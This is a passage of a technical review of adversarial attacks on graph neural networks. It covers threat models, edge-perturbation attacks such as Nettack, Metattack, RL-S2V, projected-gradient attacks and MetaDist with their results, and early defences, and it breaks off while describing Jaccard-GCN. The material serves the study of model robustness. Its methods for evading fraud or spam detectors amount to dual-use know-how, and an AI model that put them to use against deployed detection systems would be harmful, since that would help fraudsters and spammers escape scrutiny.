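# Graph neural networks under attack: the robustness of graph machine learning to changes in graph structure

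## Graph neural networks and what an attacker can change

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and a set of links between pairs of them, called edges. Social networks, payment systems, molecules and scientific literature can all be represented as graphs. A graph neural network (GNN) computes its output for each node from that node's data and its neighbours' data. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes GNNs as the default models for relational data, with uses that include recommendation, drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection.

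A graph neural network's output for a node depends on the node's neighbours, so an attacker can change that output by changing the links. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the examples of fraudsters who fake connections with high-credit customers so that a credit-scoring system overlooks them, and spammers who create fake followers to spread false news. Both can make these connections as ordinary users do, without breaking into the system that runs the model.

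### Nodes, features and labels

The accounts on a social platform form a graph in which each account is a node and an edge joins two accounts when one follows the other. The platform also holds a list of numbers for each account, such as the account's age, its posting rate and a 0 or 1 for each word that might appear in its profile. These numbers are the node's features, and stacking the lists gives a table $X$ with one row per node. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges. Its entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 if not. Because the edges ignore who follows whom, $A$ is symmetric and each edge appears in it twice.

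Suppose moderators have labelled a few hundred accounts as spam or genuine. Inferring the labels of the other accounts is a node classification task. Edges help when the graph shows homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. For example, if spam accounts mostly follow other spam accounts, an account's neighbours are evidence of its class. Heterophily is the opposite tendency, in which links mostly join nodes of different classes.

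Node classification can be transductive or inductive. In transductive learning, the test nodes are already in the graph during training, with their features and edges but without their labels. In inductive learning, the model has to classify nodes that join the graph after training.

### The graph convolutional network

The standard simple GNN, and the usual undefended baseline in robustness research, is the graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. It consists of a few layers, each of which computes

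$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row of numbers per node, and before the first layer it is the feature table $X$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and multiplying by it transforms every node's row in the same way. The matrix $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with ones down the diagonal, which makes every node a neighbour of itself. Multiplying by $\tilde{A}$ adds up the rows of a node and its neighbours. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ contains the degrees $d_i$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, itself included. The two factors $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ scale the sums down so that nodes with many neighbours do not get very large values. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with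 zero.

For a single node $i$, the operation is a weighted sum over its neighbours, in which neighbour $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. This is close to an average, except that neighbours with many links count for less. In the last layer, a softmax function replaces $\sigma$ and turns the scores into class probabilities. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers. With two layers, each prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away.

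### What one new edge does

Strip the layer down to a plain average of one score per node, and let a positive average mean class A (spam) and a negative one class B (genuine). A spammer's account has a score of 0.2 and two neighbours with scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The average is

$$(0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.4,$$

and the model correctly assigns class A. Now the spammer adds one edge, to an account whose score is −1.4. The average becomes

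$$(0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 - 1.4)/4 = -0.05,$$

and the prediction flips to class B. Deleting edges would not have worked here. Even with both neighbours gone, the account's own score of 0.2 keeps it in class A.

An account that averages ten scores summing to 4.0 also has an average of 0.4, but the same new edge lowers it only to $(4.0 - 1.4)/11$, or about 0.24, so the account stays in class A. Flipping it would take three such edges, and flipping an account that averages thirty scores with the same average would take nine. In general, the number of edges needed grows in proportion to the number of scores in the average, so nodes with few links are easier to attack.

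Real models behave much the same way when an attack targets one node at a time. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, found that the number of changes needed to make a model misclassify a node is usually proportional to the node's degree. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran seven attacks on four undefended models and measured misclassification rates of only 5% to 28% on high-degree nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues observed, however, that attacks on many nodes at once tend to cause misclassification about equally across nodes of all degrees.

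In an actual GCN, a neighbour's weight also depends on its own degree. After the attack the spammer's account has $d_i = 4$. If the new neighbour has no other links, so that $d_j = 2$, its weight in the sum is $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35. If the new neighbour is a popular account with $d_j = 100$, its weight is 0.05, and the edge has much less effect than it would under a plain average.

Ngo and colleagues tested how often changing a single edge after training makes a GCN misclassify a target node. On each of three citation graphs, the best attack made the model misclassify between 32% and 36% of the targets, all of which it had classified correctly beforehand. These rates don't apply to typical nodes, because the researchers chose many targets with extreme degrees or extreme confidence.

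### The attacker's goal, knowledge, timing and budget

Papers on this subject begin by specifying a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants and can do. Results obtained under different threat models are often not comparable.

A local attack tries to change the prediction for one node, while a global attack tries to lower accuracy over many nodes with a single shared budget. Jin and colleagues make roughly the same distinction, using the terms "targeted" and "untargeted". An attacker can sometimes change a node's prediction without modifying the node itself. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, describe a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for another account the fraudster doesn't control. This can work in a two-layer GCN because a node's prediction depends on nodes up to two edges away.

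Jin and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, the training data and the labels. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the parameters, and so trains a substitute, called a surrogate model, and plans the changes against it. A transfer attack applies changes computed on one model to another. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels, but can observe the graph and its features and query the model for outputs. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat.

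White-box access is rare in practice, and researchers disagree about how much weight to give it. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) defend it in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* as the way to learn how a model behaves under worst-case changes and whether a defence works. Ngo and colleagues used the grey-box setting for most of their tests because they consider full access often unrealistic. Both choices are reasonable, but they serve different purposes. A grey-box test estimates the damage a plausible outsider could do today, and a model may do well on it only because the surrogate was a poor match.

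An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model's parameters are fixed, whereas a poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns from corrupted data. Mujkanovic and colleagues match evasion with inductive learning and poisoning with transductive learning, because a transductive model trains on the same graph it will classify, and any change to that graph also changes the training data. Many papers nevertheless tested evasion in the transductive setting. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a model can pass such a test by memorising the clean training graph.

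The budget, $\Delta$, is the largest number of edges that the attacker may add or delete. For local attacks, researchers often set it relative to the target's degree, so a budget of 70% allows up to seven edge changes for a node with ten neighbours. For global attacks, they set it as a share of all edges, and small percentages can be misleading. On Cora ML, a citation graph common in this research, Gosch and colleagues calculate that 5% comes to 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 neighbours. Under a purely global budget, the attacker can use many of those changes on a few nodes and replace their neighbourhoods entirely, in which case the old labels may no longer be correct.

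An attacker might also edit features or add whole fake nodes, but most research concerns edges between existing nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues examined seven defences, only one of which came with any discussion of feature changes.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $f_\theta(A, X)$ for the predictions of a GNN with parameters $\theta$, $y$ for the correct labels and $A'$ for the altered adjacency matrix. An evasion attack is then a constrained maximisation:

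$$\max_{A'} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta}(A', X),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A' - A \rVert_0 \le 2\Delta$$

The expression $\lVert A' - A \rVert_0$ counts the entries in which the two matrices differ, and the factor 2 accounts for each edge occupying two entries. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ measures how wrong the predictions are. In many attacks, it is based on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A prediction is wrong when its margin is negative.

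In a poisoning attack the parameters are no longer fixed, because they result from training on the altered graph. That adds a second problem inside the first:

$$\max_{A'} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A', X),\, y\big)$$

with the same budget as before. Every candidate graph yields its own trained model, so judging one candidate exactly means training a network from scratch. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, call this two-level problem highly challenging even before the peculiarities of graphs come in.

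Those peculiarities separate this field from the older study of attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, and the gradient of the loss (its rate of change with respect to each input) shows which slight changes do the most harm. An edge, however, is either there or not. The gradient still gives the effect of a tiny change in an entry of $A$, but the attacker has to change the entry from 0 to 1, which may have a quite different effect.

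The attacker also has many options, since a graph with $n$ nodes has about $n^2/2$ pairs to link or unlink. Cora, a graph of only 2,708 papers, has 3.7 million pairs, and there are more than $10^{30}$ ways to choose five of them. Memory also becomes a limit on fairly small graphs. Geisler and colleagues estimate that an attack that stores every possible edge of Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes, needs around 20 gigabytes.

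Nodes also depend on one another. An image classifier handles each picture separately, but adding one edge to a graph can change the predictions for every node within two steps of it. The new edge also raises the degree of the two nodes it connects, which changes the weights of all their other edges. How much a change helps the attacker therefore depends on the changes already made, and the best pair of changes may not be the two that work best individually.

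### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

The goal is to measure a model's accuracy on the worst graph an attacker can produce within the budget. There are too many possible graphs to search them all, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds on that accuracy.

An attack finds one bad graph. Accuracy on that graph is an upper bound on true robustness, because accuracy on the worst graph can only be equal or lower. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction, and the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified gives a lower bound. For the account with ten scores, if −1.4 is the lowest score in the network, then no single added edge can pull the average below 0.24, and we can establish this without trying every edge.

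Suppose the strongest known attack leaves 65% of nodes correctly classified and certificates cover 40%. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, and a better attack or a better proof would narrow the gap. High accuracy under attack is therefore not enough to show that a defence works, because the attack may have been weak. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that a fair test requires the strongest attack one can devise.

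### The graph-blind baseline and the standard datasets

The graph-blind baseline, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), is an ordinary neural network that takes only a node's own features as input, so changes to edges cannot affect it. It is usually much less accurate than a GNN on a clean graph, but the GNN's accuracy falls under attack. If it falls below the MLP's, the operator would do better to ignore the graph. Zügner and Günnemann showed that attackers can cause this without any access to the GNN they attack.

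The table compares the accuracy of the baseline and a GCN on the four graphs that appear most often. The figures for the first three come from Kipf and Welling, and those for the fourth come from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of larger datasets with fixed rules for testing.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 55.1% | 81.5% |
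| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | 46.5% | 70.3% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 71.4% | 79.0% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 55.5% | 71.7% |

The difference between the last two columns is the accuracy a GNN gains from using the edges. An attacker has to eliminate this gain to make the graph useless. The gain is 26 percentage points on Cora but less than 8 on Pubmed, so a GNN on Pubmed falls behind the baseline after a much smaller loss of accuracy.

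All four are citation graphs, in which nodes are papers and edges are citations. In Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the features record the words in each document. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class, with every other paper already in the graph, and these three datasets are transductive by design. Copies of the datasets differ somewhat. Ngo and colleagues list 5,069 edges for Cora and 3,668 for Citeseer.

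The larger graph, ogbn-arxiv, contains computer science papers from the arXiv preprint server, and the task is to predict which of 40 subject areas each paper belongs to. Each paper's features are the average of numerical representations of the words in its title and abstract. The papers are split by date, with those up to 2017 for training, those from 2018 for tuning and those from 2019 onwards for testing, which is closer to how someone would use such a model. The graph has about 14 billion possible edges, which is more than many methods can handle. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their main experiments on Cora ML and Citeseer because most of the defences they studied could barely run on anything larger.

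## 2018–2019: The first attacks on graph structure

Two research groups, working in parallel, published the first attacks on graph neural networks in 2018. Zügner and colleagues wrote Nettack, an algorithm that picks a few changes to a graph to make a model misclassify one chosen node. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a second neural network to choose which edges to change, and also attacked models that classify whole graphs. Attacks on a model's overall accuracy followed in 2019. These methods differ mainly in how they estimate which change will do the most damage.

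### How Nettack chooses its changes

Nettack works in the grey-box setting, so the attacker plans the changes on a surrogate. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between its layers, so its two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$. Its class scores are

$$Z = \hat{A}^2 X W, \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

The attacker trains $W$ once on the clean graph and does not retrain it, so $XW$ is a fixed table with one row of class scores per node. The target's scores are a sum of these rows, weighted by the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$. An edge change affects only those weights.

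Nettack rates each candidate edge by the result it would produce. If $v_0$ is the target, $c_{\text{old}}$ its original class and $\hat{A}'$ the matrix after the change, the rating is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} \big[\hat{A}'^2 X W\big]_{v_0 c} - \big[\hat{A}'^2 X W\big]_{v_0 c_{\text{old}}}$$

The rating is the margin with its sign reversed. If the target scores 2.0 for its original class and 1.2 for the runner-up, the rating is −0.8. An edge that changes these scores to 1.7 and 1.9 has a rating of 0.2. A positive rating means that the surrogate now misclassifies the target.

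Nettack rates every allowed change, makes the one with the highest rating, and repeats this on the altered graph until it has used up the budget. This greedy search can miss a pair of edges that would work well only together, but it is fast. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates an entry of $\hat{A}^2$ in constant time, and most entries in the target's row are zero because only nodes within two steps influence it. Nettack can also change features, and at each step it makes the edge or feature change with the highest rating.

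Rating each change exactly is more accurate than following the gradient. In the earlier example, the spammer's account averages scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. If an edge to the account with a score of −1.4 is added with strength $a$ between 0 and 1, the average becomes $(1.2 - 1.4a)/(3 + a)$. Its slope at $a = 0$ is −0.6, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.6, but adding the whole edge lowers the average by only 0.45. When Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the true changes in the surrogate's loss, the two often differed widely and sometimes had opposite signs.

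### The test for unnoticeable changes

Zügner and colleagues also wanted the changes to escape notice. Nobody can inspect a graph of thousands of nodes by eye, so they used a statistical test on the degrees. In many real networks the share of nodes with degree $d$ falls off roughly as a power law, $d^{-\alpha}$. The test fits one exponent $\alpha$ to the original graph, one to the altered graph and one to the degrees of both graphs pooled together, and computes

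$$\Lambda = 2\,(\ell_{\text{original}} + \ell_{\text{altered}} - \ell_{\text{pooled}})$$

where each $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of a fit. A value near zero means that a single power law describes both graphs about as well as two separate ones. Nettack rejects any edge change that would bring $\Lambda$ to about 0.004 or more. That threshold is strict: two sets of degrees drawn from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. For features there is a separate rule, under which the attacker may add a word to a paper only if it already occurs often enough alongside that paper's other words elsewhere in the data.

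The attack succeeded on the surrogate with or without these rules. Zügner and colleagues concluded that unnoticeable attacks are possible. Another explanation is that the test checks the degree distribution of the whole graph, which a few edges around one node hardly affect. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the target's correct class is still the same, an objection that researchers took up in 2023.

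### How often Nettack succeeded

In a direct attack, the attacker changes the target's own edges and features. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls other nodes, and every change has to involve one of them. Zügner and colleagues used five random neighbours of the target as influencers.

They tested on the largest connected component of three graphs. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, and Citeseer has 2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges. PolBlogs has 1,222 political blogs joined by 16,714 links, and its nodes have no features. In each of five runs, they chose 40 targets that the surrogate classified correctly on the clean graph: the 10 with the largest margins, the 10 with the smallest, and 20 at random. The budget was the target's degree plus two. After each attack they trained a new model on the altered graph, which makes these poisoning attacks. The table gives the share of targets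 that a GCN still classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random edges to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Gradient method | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack, influencer | 67% | 62% | 86% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |

The same changes worked on models quite unlike the surrogate. DeepWalk learns a representation of each node from random walks over the graph, without using features or labels. With DeepWalk, the share of target nodes classified correctly on Cora-ML fell from 82% to 2%. A column network, another kind of GNN, was less affected and still classified 17% of targets correctly on Cora-ML and 47% on PolBlogs.

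The generous budget explains part of this success. An attacker can make six changes to the links of a node with four neighbours, so its new neighbours can outnumber its old ones, and even random links to other classes did considerable damage. The budget also grows with the node's degree, which removes most of the protection that well-connected nodes would otherwise have. After Nettack's changes, the model correctly classified only 5% of the targets with 100 or more links.

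Zügner and colleagues then tested an attacker who sees only part of the graph. They gave Nettack a piece of Cora-ML centred on the target, copied its changes into the full graph and trained a GCN on the result. With 10% of the graph visible, a direct attack still did serious damage, although it needed more changes than it did with the whole graph visible. Influencer attacks needed about 75% of the graph to be visible.

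### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

Dai and colleagues assumed an attacker with less information. Their main method, RL-S2V, needs only the labels that the model outputs, and it learns by trial and error which edges to change. At each step it adds or deletes one edge, based on the graph as altered so far. Once it has used its budget, it receives a reward of 1 if the model's answer is wrong and −1 if the answer is right. Over many attempts, it uses Q-learning to learn a function $Q$ that estimates the final reward for each possible move, and it then makes the move with the highest estimate.

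In a graph with $n$ nodes, the attacker has about $n^2$ possible moves, too many to rate at every step. Dai and colleagues therefore split each move in two, so that the learner picks one end of the edge and then the other. For a graph of 100 nodes, that means rating 200 options instead of 10,000. The function $Q$ is itself a graph neural network, so it can handle new graphs. Once trained, the attacker can alter these graphs without querying the model.

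The first experiments were on graph classification, in which a model gives a single label to an entire graph, such as the function of a drug molecule. Dai and colleagues generated 15,000 random graphs and trained a GNN to tell whether each consisted of one, two or three disconnected pieces. A simple program can count the pieces exactly, so they could reject any edit that changed the correct answer, a check that is not possible with citation graphs. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, the model's accuracy was between 93% and 98%, depending on how many layers it had. RL-S2V lowered it to between 49% and 61%, while random edits lowered it to between 74% and 86%. On new graphs that the attacker could not query, accuracy fell to between 45% and 60%. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, the attack lowered the accuracy of a five-layer model only from 99% to 91%.

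For node classification, Dai and colleagues let the attacker delete only one edge, within two steps of the target node, because larger changes might alter the correct label. This left few enough options to try them all, so they could compare RL-S2V with the best possible attack. On Cora, RL-S2V lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2%, and the best possible attack would have lowered it to 70.7%. On a graph of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, taken from one day of online trade, RL-S2V lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 85.4%, and the best possible attack would have lowered it to 85.2%. The attacker did worse when it could not query the model, lowering accuracy on Cora from 80.2% to 75.0% when 70.8% was possible.

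These losses are much smaller than those Nettack causes, because Nettack makes at least three changes per target and can add edges as well as delete them. Unlike the other attacks, the exhaustive search shows that for about nine in ten of Cora's test nodes, no single deletion changed a correct prediction by this GCN to a wrong one.

### Metattack: differentiating through training

Nettack does not account for how its changes affect training, which is the hardest part of a poisoning attack. It chooses changes using a model with fixed weights, and the attack succeeds only if those changes still work after someone trains a new model. Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, accounts for training and aims to reduce accuracy over the whole graph.

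The idea comes from meta-learning, in which researchers tune the settings of a learning procedure by computing how those settings affect the trained model. Zügner and Günnemann treat the adjacency matrix as such a setting. Training by gradient descent is a chain of small steps,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A, X)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Every step depends on $A$, so the final weights $\theta_T$ do too, and the chain rule gives their derivative. The meta-gradient is the total effect of an edge on the attacker's loss after training:

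$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

The first term is the effect the edge would have if the weights stayed the same, and the second is its effect through the weights.

Metattack trains the same linearised surrogate as Nettack for 100 steps, computes the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes, and multiplies it by $1 - 2A_{ij}$. This factor is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, because deleting an edge lowers its entry from 1 to 0. The algorithm flips the pair with the highest result, retrains the surrogate from scratch and repeats. A budget of 5% on Cora-ML allows 399 flips, so the surrogate is trained 399 times. Every flip must pass Nettack's degree test and leave no node without edges.

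The attacker wants to cause errors on the unlabelled nodes but does not know their labels. The version of Metattack that is stronger overall uses the surrogate's predictions on the clean graph in place of those labels. The next table shows its effect on a GCN's error rate when 10% of the nodes are labelled.

| Share of edges changed | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
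| 1% | 17.0% | 29.2% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 26.1% |

At 1%, the effect on the two citation graphs is within or close to the margin of error. At 5%, the effect is clear and depends almost entirely on the second term of the meta-gradient. When Zügner and Günnemann kept only the first term, the error rate on Cora-ML rose only to 17.2%.

In another experiment, Zügner and Günnemann used Metattack to change 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, trained one GCN on the clean graph and another on the altered graph, and tested each on both graphs. The GCN trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one. The GCN trained on the altered graph was only 52% accurate, even on the clean graph. So Metattack does its harm by corrupting the weights the model learns, and these particular edge changes would do little harm to a model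 trained on clean data.

On Citeseer, changing 5% of the edges reduced the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 65.4%, below that of a logistic regression that uses only the nodes' features. The regression's accuracy must lie between these two figures, so the original edges can have added at most about six percentage points to the GCN's accuracy in this experiment. In Kipf and Welling's test, which used fewer labels, the edges added almost 24 points. The attack did make the graph harmful to accuracy, but in a case where the graph had helped little before the attack.

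Zügner and Günnemann also limited the attacker to a part of the graph containing 30% of the nodes. After changes to 10% of the edges, the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML rose from 16.6% to 21.2%. On Citeseer, the attack had no measurable effect on the GCN (28.5% to 28.7%), but a column network lost about three percentage points of accuracy.

Metattack's main practical limit is memory, because it computes a value for every pair of nodes and stores the weights from every training step. Zügner and Günnemann estimated that an ordinary graphics card could handle graphs of up to roughly 20,000 nodes. Researchers later developed attacks that scale to larger graphs.

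### The projected gradient attack

Metattack and Nettack both commit to one edge at a time. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, optimise all the changes together. They give each pair of nodes a variable $s_{ij}$, which is 1 if the attacker flips the pair and 0 if not, and then relax the problem by allowing any value between 0 and 1. The altered matrix has entries

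$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij} + (1 - 2A_{ij})\, s_{ij}$$

so $s_{ij} = 0.3$ turns a missing edge into three-tenths of an edge, and an existing edge into seven-tenths of one. With continuous variables, the attacker can use the same gradient steps as in attacks on image classifiers:

$$s \leftarrow \Pi\big(s + \eta\, \nabla_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big)$$

The number $\eta$ is the step size. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves $s$ to the nearest point within the budget $\Delta$. It clips every value to between 0 and 1. If the clipped values would add up to more than $\Delta$, it first subtracts the same amount from every value, chosen so that the sum after clipping is $\Delta$. For example, if the budget is one edge and a step gives three pairs the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 2, subtracting a third from each leaves about 0.57, 0.37 and 0.07, which add up to 1.

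Xu and colleagues tried two losses. One is cross-entropy, which models usually minimise in training. The other is a margin-based loss that stops rewarding the attacker once a node is misclassified by a set amount, so that the attack does not keep targeting that node.

After 200 steps, the attacker has a fraction for each possible edge flip, but each edge must be either flipped or left unchanged. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the fractions as probabilities and draw 20 random sets of flips. They discard the sets that exceed the allowed number of flips and keep the most damaging of the rest.

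The integrality gap is the difference between the best value of a relaxed problem and the best value with whole numbers. In the spammer example, half an edge to the account with a score of −1.4 gives an average of $(1.2 - 0.7)/3.5$, or about 0.14, but a real graph can only give 0.4 without the edge or −0.05 with it. With thousands of fractional edges, the sampled graph may be considerably less harmful than the fractional solution. Xu and colleagues call their sampling near-optimal but do not measure the gap. The gradient steps may also stop short of the best fractional solution, because the loss has many local optima.

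Even so, the attack was the strongest of its time against a fixed model. With 5% of the edges changed, it raised a GCN's error rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy attack on the same weights reached 25.2%, and Metattack reached 22.7%, though Metattack was at a disadvantage because it is designed for retrained models and this one was fixed. For retrained models, Xu and colleagues built a second version, the min-max attack, which alternates between updating the model's weights and updating the edge flips. It performed about as well as Metattack, with error rates of 30.8% against Metattack's 29.6% on Cora and 39.6% against 39.7% on Citeseer. Xu and colleagues caution that poorly trained weights may have caused some of these errors. They also used the attack to train more robust models, an approach whose problems became clear in 2023.

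The version of the attack for fixed models works poorly for poisoning. In *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) used it to alter 5% of Cora's edges, then trained a new GCN on the altered graph. Accuracy was 83.7% with the cross-entropy loss and 80.5% with the margin loss, compared with 82.8% on the clean graph.

### Why a few edges seemed to be enough

The early papers attributed the weakness to the same mechanism that makes GNNs accurate. Zügner and colleagues had thought that combining evidence from many nodes might either make predictions more stable or spread the effects of a single manipulation, and their results favoured the second possibility. Since attacks planned using only a linear surrogate worked on several other models, the weakness seemed to lie in averaging over neighbours rather than in the details of any one network.

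Homophily helps explain which edge changes do harm. If linked nodes usually share a class, a link between classes is misleading evidence. Of Metattack's changes to Cora-ML, 71% added edges between nodes of different classes and another 15% deleted edges within a class, which fits this explanation. But Zügner and Günnemann showed that it can't be the whole explanation by comparing Metattack with DICE, a method that adds random edges between classes and deletes random edges within them. Although DICE used every node's true label, changing 5% of the edges raised the error rate on Cora-ML only to 18.0%, against 24.5% for Metattack. The choice of particular edges therefore matters a great deal, but Zügner and Günnemann could not find what distinguished the ones Metattack chose. The edges it added resembled ordinary edges in their centrality and in the degrees of the nodes they joined, except that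 they were slightly more likely to join nodes that were far apart and had few links.

By 2020, Jin and colleagues had compiled a longer list of symptoms. On Cora, with a budget of 5%, Metattack added 226 edges and deleted 27. Most of the new edges joined nodes with very dissimilar features. The rank of the adjacency matrix, which measures how many independent patterns of links it contains, rose from 2,192 to 2,263. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, fell from 0.238 to 0.223. These symptoms don't explain why the edges are harmful, and scattering random edges over a sparse graph would probably also raise the rank and lower the clustering, but they gave designers of defences something to look for.

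The phrase "a few edges" also needs qualifying. Nettack has a generous budget, and Metattack's 399 changes to Cora-ML can reach a large part of the neighbourhoods that the model trains on, because only 281 nodes are labelled.

### MetaDist, a recent successor to Metattack

Researchers still use meta-gradients for poisoning attacks. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies them to models that predict missing edges. For node classification, Peng and Xu presented MetaDist at the AAAI conference in 2026. MetaDist keeps Metattack's cycle of retraining and flipping one edge but changes the loss that the attacker maximises.

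Peng and Xu see two faults in Metattack's guessed labels. A node to which the surrogate gives a 51% chance of class A counts fully as class A, and the guesses date from the clean graph and are never updated. In MetaDist, a "teacher" model trained on the clean graph supplies full probabilities $p$ instead of labels, and a "student" model trained on the altered graph gives probabilities $q$. The attacker looks for edges that increase the disagreement between them, averaged over the unlabelled nodes $V_U$:

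$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{|V_U|} \sum_{i \in V_U} \sum_{c} q_{ic} \log \frac{q_{ic}}{p_{ic}}$$

This quantity is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Peng and Xu chose because it directs the attack's budget toward uncertain nodes. With Metattack's cross-entropy loss, a node's influence on the attack is $2(1 - q)$, where $q$ is the student's probability for the correct class. A misclassified node with $q = 0.01$ has an influence of 1.98, while an uncertain node with $q = 0.5$ has an influence of only 1. The attack therefore wastes edges on nodes that are already misclassified. Under the reverse divergence, with two classes and a teacher confidence of 95%, the misclassified node's influence is about 0.15 and the uncertain node's is about 1.47.

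After each round, the teacher also takes one training step, using the student's gradient, to adapt to the altered graph. Fully retraining the teacher would make it identical to the student, leaving no disagreement to increase.

The table shows a GCN's accuracy after each attack changed 5% of the edges. The third column gives the best result among the other attacks that Peng and Xu tested.

| Graph | Clean | Metattack | Best other attack | MetaDist |
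|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.8% | 75.2% | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| Citeseer | 72.1% | 68.3% | 60.5% | 57.6% |
| PolBlogs | 95.2% | 77.6% | 74.0% | 68.1% |
| Cora-ML | 85.6% | 80.6% | 75.4% | 73.8% |

Most of MetaDist's improvement over Metattack comes from the loss. Accuracy on Cora was 75.0% with the ordinary divergence instead of the reverse one, about the same as under Metattack, but 68.4% without the teacher's updates. MetaDist's lead may be somewhat overstated. In these tests on Cora-ML, MetaDist lowered the GCN's accuracy by nearly 12 percentage points and Metattack lowered it by 5, but Metattack lowered it by almost 8 in Zügner and Günnemann's own tests.

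MetaDist also lowered the accuracy of three models with built-in defences, published between 2019 and 2021, even though Peng and Xu had planned the changes on an undefended surrogate. After the attack, the three models classified between 71.8% and 78.7% of nodes in Cora correctly, compared with 67.2% for the plain GCN.

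## 2019–2020: Defences that filter or down-weight suspicious edges

The first defences relied on traces that early attacks left in the graph. Two observations had the most influence. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019), Wu, Wang and colleagues noticed that attacks mostly link a target to nodes whose features differ from its own. In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues reported that Nettack mostly alters the fine detail of the adjacency matrix, the high-frequency part of its spectrum. Some researchers used such traces to clean the graph, while others left the graph unchanged and had the model give suspicious neighbours less weight when averaging.

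### Jaccard-GCN: deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

Wu and colleagues used Nettack to attack the node in Cora-ML that a GCN had classified correctly with the most confidence. After the attack, the GCN misclassified the node with 99.8% confidence. When they let the model learn a weight for every edge while it trained on the attacked graph, it classified the node correctly with 91.2% confidence. It had learned low weights for most of the edges to nodes that shared few or no features with the target.

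They concluded that nobody needs to learn the weights, because a simple filter can delete such edges before training. Jaccard-GCN measures the similarity of two linked nodes $u$ and $v$ with binary features as

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

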